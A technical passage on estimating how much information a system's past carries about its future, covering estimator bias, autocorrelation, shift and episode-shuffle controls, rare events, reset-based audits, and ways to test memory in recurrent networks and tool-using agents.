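A symbol can share at most 2 bits of information with its past. With ten-step histories, nearly every history occurs only once in the sample, so each one seems to determine the next symbol.

A short history avoids this bias but can miss real memory. Suppose each symbol copies the one six steps earlier half the time and is random otherwise. Histories of up to five steps give no information about the next symbol, while a six-step history gives 0.45 bits. Counting six-step histories in 10,000 samples produces an estimate of 1.21 bits, and reducing the predicted bias to 0.05 bits takes about 177,000 samples.

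In their study of brain scans, Gohil and colleagues chose a history length of two steps because it gave the highest storage after correcting for bias. Choosing the length this way is sensible, but a search that stops at the first peak can end too early. In the six-step example, the corrected value would stay near 0 for the first five lengths.

Including a second component's history makes the problem worse. Transfer entropy is the information that one series' past adds about another series' next value, beyond what that other series' own past provides. *Transfer entropy for finite data* (2025) reports that estimates for unrelated random series are too high when the series are short or have many symbols. With 25 symbols, 10,000 steps and histories of only one step, estimating from counts gives about 1.1 bits on average, although the true value is 0.

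Some methods need only a generous upper limit on the history length. *Universal Estimation of the Fisher Information for Processes with Memory* (2026) tests this for Fisher information, which measures how precisely data can determine a parameter. With such a limit, the paper's estimator gave sample sizes within 3 percent of the correct ones. An estimator with the wrong fixed length gave sample sizes that were either about ten times too large or missed the target precision.

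### Blocks of growing length

Another approach is to measure how much each extra step of history adds. Morawski, Després and Rehm (2025), in *How Patterns Dictate Learnability in Sequential Data*, estimate the mutual information between a block of past steps and a block of future steps, then lengthen the past block. If the future block is long enough, going from k to k + 1 past steps adds

Λ(k) = H(next | last k steps) − H(next | whole past).

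Λ(k) is the extra uncertainty about the next step from seeing only the last k steps. If the process depends only on its last m steps, Λ(k) is 0 from k = m onward. In tests on three-dimensional processes that depended on their last 5 or 10 steps, the estimated Λ(k) fell sharply at the correct k. Because noisy estimates rarely reach exactly 0, Morawski and colleagues treated anything below 0.02 nats as 0.

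A cut-off like this can miss memory that fades slowly. For a coin of unknown bias, Λ(k) is about 1/(2k) nats, which falls below 0.02 after 25 flips. Each later gain is small, but their sum grows without limit.

The estimator can also make the curve appear to end too early. Once two successive blocks reach the ceiling of a contrastive estimate, their difference is 0 regardless of how much memory the process has. Estimates were also often too low in high dimensions. For a ten-dimensional process with 5.1 nats of predictive information, five neural estimators gave between 2.9 and 3.6 nats. Long histories also caused overestimates. On a sequence of 10 million steps in which only the last step mattered, the method suggested history lengths of 9 and 10.

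For text, Chen, Mayné i Comas and colleagues (2025), in *L²M*, replaced counts with a language model's probabilities. They split each text into halves X and Y and averaged

log q(Y|X) − log q(Y),

where q is the model's probability. Using Llama 3.1 405B on Wikipedia and on books from before 1919, they found that the information between the halves grew as a power of the text's length, across thousands of tokens. If that growth continues, no fixed history length captures everything that the past of a text reveals about its future.

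Like the difference of log losses in the last section, this estimate can be too high or too low. For example, a model that had memorised some of the books could make the halves look more closely related than they are. Adding text to a block can never reduce the true information it shares with another, which provides a useful check. Chen and colleagues point out that an earlier study failed this check, because its estimators gave a higher value for the information 50 tokens shared with the next 50 than with the next 150.

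### What one long run is worth

Successive steps of a run are often similar, a property called autocorrelation. If the correlation between two steps falls by a factor r with each step between them, N steps estimate an average about as precisely as

N(1 − r)/(1 + r)

independent samples. For r = 0.99, 10,000 steps are worth about 50. To match 10,000 independent samples, the researcher would have to record about 2 million steps. State that changes slowly, which is often the state a study of memory is about, is therefore expensive to measure from one run.

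The loss of independent samples is different when a researcher relates two series to each other. *Assessing the Significance of Directed and Multivariate Measures of Linear Dependence* (Cliff, Novelli and colleagues, 2020) uses a formula for the error in a correlation that multiplies the two series' autocorrelations together. If both series have r = 0.99, 10,000 steps are worth about 100 independent samples. If either series is independent from step to step, all 10,000 count. A researcher who can choose a network's inputs should therefore use fresh random inputs at each step where the task allows it.

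Ignoring autocorrelation makes unrelated series look related. When both series have an autocorrelation of 0.99, their sample correlation varies about ten times as much as a standard test assumes, so a test designed for a 5 percent false-positive rate has a rate of 84 percent. A longer run doesn't help, because the actual and assumed variation shrink at the same rate. In brain recordings, Cliff and colleagues found false-positive rates above 80 percent for a standard test of mutual information. Their correction uses the effective number of samples instead of the number of steps.

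The error in estimated mutual information grows with the size of the state. For two unrelated sets of 32 Gaussian variables, the true value is zero, but the usual estimate averages 0.07 bits from 10,000 independent samples and about 12 bits from 100. A slow 32-unit network recorded for 10,000 steps is closer to the 100-sample case because its successive states are similar.

Nearest-neighbour estimates also have a problem because the states closest in value are often just the previous and next steps. Gohil and colleagues did not count samples within 15 steps of each other as neighbours, a gap longer than any significant autocorrelation in their data. This removes neighbours that are similar only because they are close in time, but it does not add independent samples.

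### Controls that keep each series' own correlation

A common control is to shuffle one series and estimate the mutual information again. Shuffling the steps individually destroys the series' autocorrelation as well as its relation to the other series. The shuffled estimates then vary too little, and as *Detecting causal associations in large nonlinear time series datasets* (2017) warns, the comparison gives too many false positives. Removing the autocorrelation with a fitted model before testing is also unreliable. *A rigorous and versatile statistical test for correlations between stationary time series* cites simulations in which such tests had high false-positive rates.

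A circular shift moves the first s values of one series to its end. This keeps most of the autocorrelation, because nearly all neighbouring values stay together, but the values no longer line up with the other series. *Causality and Information Transfer Between the Solar Wind and the Magnetosphere–Ionosphere System* describes doing this 100 times, with random shifts between 1 and 99 percent of the series' length. If none of the 100 shifted estimates reaches the estimate from the unshifted series, the p-value is about 0.01.

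The method works less well if the series drifts, because the shift joins the end of the series to its beginning and creates a jump that was not in the original. *Tablet-Camera Iris Landmarks and EEG/PPG-Derived Arousal Indices During Naturalistic Reading* calls its own shift test approximate for this reason. An agent's context usually grows throughout a task, so its recordings are likely to drift.

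Circular shifts also can't test whether a constant matters. In the three-bit memory, G and K never change during an episode, so shifting either one gives a control identical to the real recording.

Shuffling whole episodes avoids both problems. *Data-driven causal analysis of observational biological time series* recommends comparing pairs of series from the same trial with pairs from different trials, and notes that one pair of autocorrelated series is effectively a single trial. For an agent, this means pairing the memory from one episode with the outcome of another, which keeps each series intact and breaks only the link between them. Three episodes are too few, because there are only six ways to match memories to outcomes and the p-value can't fall below 1/6.

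Error margins should also be calculated by episode. Suppose a researcher records 200 episodes of 50 steps each, and a probe for G is right 80 percent of the time. If the probe is right at every step of some episodes and wrong at every step of the others, the 95 percent margin is 5.5 percentage points. Treating all 10,000 steps as independent would give 0.8 points. Resampling whole episodes gives the right margin without assuming anything about how errors are related within an episode. If several episodes use the same task, the researcher should resample tasks instead.

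Training and test data should also come from different episodes. Otherwise, a flexible probe can learn to identify an episode from details of its state that are unrelated to G, then output the value of G paired with that episode in training.

### Futures that rarely occur

Suppose the three-bit system must report G after an alarm, which occurs in one episode out of 1,000, and must give one fixed answer in all other episodes. If we know whether the alarm occurred, G provides 1 bit of information about the correct answer in alarm episodes and none in the rest. The average is 0.001 bits, which is easy to mistake for 0. A researcher would need about 3,000 randomly sampled episodes for a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one alarm.

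Suwandi (2026), in *Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction*, proves that if a predictor's average excess log loss is η, its excess loss after a history that occurs with probability p can be as high as η/p. In an example that reaches this limit, a predictor is perfect except after a rare first observation, when it gives the correct next observation a probability of one half. If the rare observation occurs once in 1,000 episodes, the average loss is 0.001 bits, but the loss after it is 1 bit.

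An agent can make a rare case common through its own choices. In another of Suwandi's examples, adapted here to ten binary actions, one sequence of actions pays off with probability 1/4 and the others with probability 1/2. A predictor trained on random actions wrongly gives the exceptional sequence a 3/4 probability of paying off. The average error is below 0.001 bits, because random actions produce that sequence once in 1,024 episodes. An agent that plans with the predictor chooses that sequence every time.

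### Resetting the system and testing it

Zhang and Xu avoid waiting for rare histories by resetting the system to chosen states. Before seeing any results, the researcher fixes a set of N states, called anchors, and a bank of M tests with outcomes between 0 and 1. From each anchor, the researcher runs each test R times and averages the outcomes. With probability at least 1 − α, every average is within

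e = √(ln(2NM/α)/(2R))

of its true value.

The researcher also chooses a smaller working set of tests from the bank to use once the system is running. Two states count as distinct if their results on at least one test in the bank differ by δ or more. The margin is the smallest difference that the working set shows between any two distinct states. If the margin is positive, the working set distinguishes every pair of distinct states. The certified margin is the smallest estimated difference minus both 2e and a further allowance for states between the anchors.

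The alarm example shows why resets help. The memory has eight possible states, and the researcher can trigger the alarm after every reset. Twelve runs from each state, 96 in total, are enough to show with 95 percent confidence that G changes the answer. Showing that K changes the probability of an answer by no more than 0.1 takes about 9,200 runs, because ruling out a small effect requires many more runs than detecting a large one.

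In continuous state spaces, the number of outcomes needed grows roughly in proportion to

M × margin^−(k+2),

where k is the number of dimensions in which the state can vary the predictions. The anchors account for k of the powers, because halving their spacing in k dimensions takes 2ᵏ times as many. The other two come from the repeated trials, since halving the error of an average takes four times as many. Halving the margin therefore costs 16 times more for k = 2 and 256 times more for k = 6.

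Zhang and Xu prove that no method can improve on this exponent, k + 2, without further assumptions. Two distinct states might give the same results only in one tiny region, and each of the roughly margin^−k possible regions takes about margin^−2 trials to check. In simulations, they measured exponents of 3.14 for k = 1 and 4.18 for k = 2, close to the predicted 3 and 4.

They also audited networks that predicted whether a simulated pendulum would stay upright. With 75 anchors, 9 tests and 500 runs of each combination, they collected 337,500 outcomes in 44 seconds and certified a margin of 0.396. For k = 4 and a margin of 0.25, their formula requires about 10.3 billion outcomes, which would take about 16 days at the same speed.

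The pendulum certificate guarantees only that an approved correction to the hidden state changes no test result by 0.80 or more, on a scale from 0 to 1. The final working set contained all nine tests, so any two distinct states had to differ by at least 0.80 on it. The certified 0.396 matches 0.80 minus four times the sampling error, with nothing subtracted for states between the 75 chosen anchors. It therefore appears to cover only those anchors, and the size of that figure depends more on the number of runs than on the pendulum.

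Logs of ordinary runs cannot replace resets, because, as Zhang and Xu show, two systems can behave identically in every logged state but differently in a state that was never logged. Where logs do cover a state, the researcher has to count approximately independent blocks of time as samples, rather than single steps. Resets still leave unexamined any future that no test in the bank covers.

### Enumerating cases or building the task

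A researcher can find out what a task requires by enumerating every future, including the rarest. Mehrotra and colleagues compute the Execution Information Requirement (EIR) this way. For each history, they list the correct outputs under every allowed continuation, then count the different lists. This takes one evaluation for each pair of history and continuation. The timezone bug, with six histories and one continuation, takes six evaluations. A task with 4 symbols, ten steps of history and ten steps of continuation takes about 1.1 trillion.

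A partial enumeration still gives a lower bound, because further histories and continuations can add groups but never merge those already found. The bound can be very loose. In Stepwise Sum, checking 1,000 histories gives a lower bound of at most 10 bits, while the task requires 212.6. Mehrotra and colleagues instead proved the exact figure from the task's rules.

A researcher who builds the task can avoid most of this work, because the rules that generate the task specify which later steps depend on which earlier results. Causal tests can then use few trials. In Store–Recall, for example, the effect of restoring a missing value was large enough to detect in about ten paired trials. Mehrotra and colleagues acknowledge that their tasks leave out some of the realistic content that agents could use to guess missing information, so results from a constructed task may not carry over to ordinary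 work.

### Choosing a method for a small recurrent network

Suppose a researcher can freely run and reset a 32-unit recurrent network and wants to know which parts of its state affect its later outputs. Estimating the mutual information between the whole state and all future inputs would be a poor start, because the estimate takes many samples and leaves out the network's outputs.

A better start is to generate 2,000 separate episodes, each with two random bits in its input, only one of which the task requires. The researcher takes one state from each episode, trains probes for both bits on 1,500 of these states, and tests them on the other 500. As with the planted numbers in the last section, the probes' log loss gives a lower bound on how much information the state holds about each bit.

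The next step is finding which bit the network uses. The researcher takes pairs of episodes that differ in only one bit, swaps the part of the state that the probe identified, and runs both networks on the same later inputs, which should include some that are rare in training but make the bit matter. If the network is deterministic, one run per input is enough, which removes the two powers of the margin that come from repeated trials. With k = 2, halving the margin then requires 4 times as many runs instead of 16 times as many.

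To measure how far back the outputs depend on the input, a researcher can restart the network from its initial state, feed it only the last k inputs, and increase k until the outputs match those of the full run. This method doesn't require a table of possible histories. The restarted network may be in an unusual state at first, which can cause mismatches at small k and make the network seem to need more history than it does.

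### Choosing a method for a tool-using agent

When an agent works with files and web pages, each episode may take minutes and cost money, and the same observation may never occur twice. Counting histories won't work in this setting, and a few hundred episodes are too few for a general estimate of mutual information. The researcher can still plant a fact, such as a random delivery date, in an early step and build a later step that requires it.

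The researcher saves a snapshot of the agent's context, notes and files before the later step. The researcher then runs the agent from that snapshot three times, once with the planted fact intact, once with the fact removed from every location, and once with an irrelevant fact of the same length substituted for it. A separate check records whether the agent's memory system kept the fact and whether the agent retrieved it.

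The number of tasks needed depends on the size of the effect. If the fact turns failure into success in 15 percent of tasks and success into failure in 5 percent, the average gain is 0.10. Measuring it to within 0.05 with 95 percent confidence takes about 290 different tasks, or 870 runs for the three conditions. Repeating the same few tasks would reduce the noise from the model's random choices but would give little information about other tasks.

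If the fact matters only after a rare event, the researcher should trigger that event in half of the tasks and report the results for the two halves separately. Weighting the two results by how often the event occurs in practice gives the average effect. The researcher can use logs from ordinary use to estimate that frequency and to choose which facts to plant. If the agent's memory is in a hosted service that can't be restored from a snapshot, the researcher can randomly assign tasks to versions with and without the fact, but will need more tasks because the runs are no longer matched.
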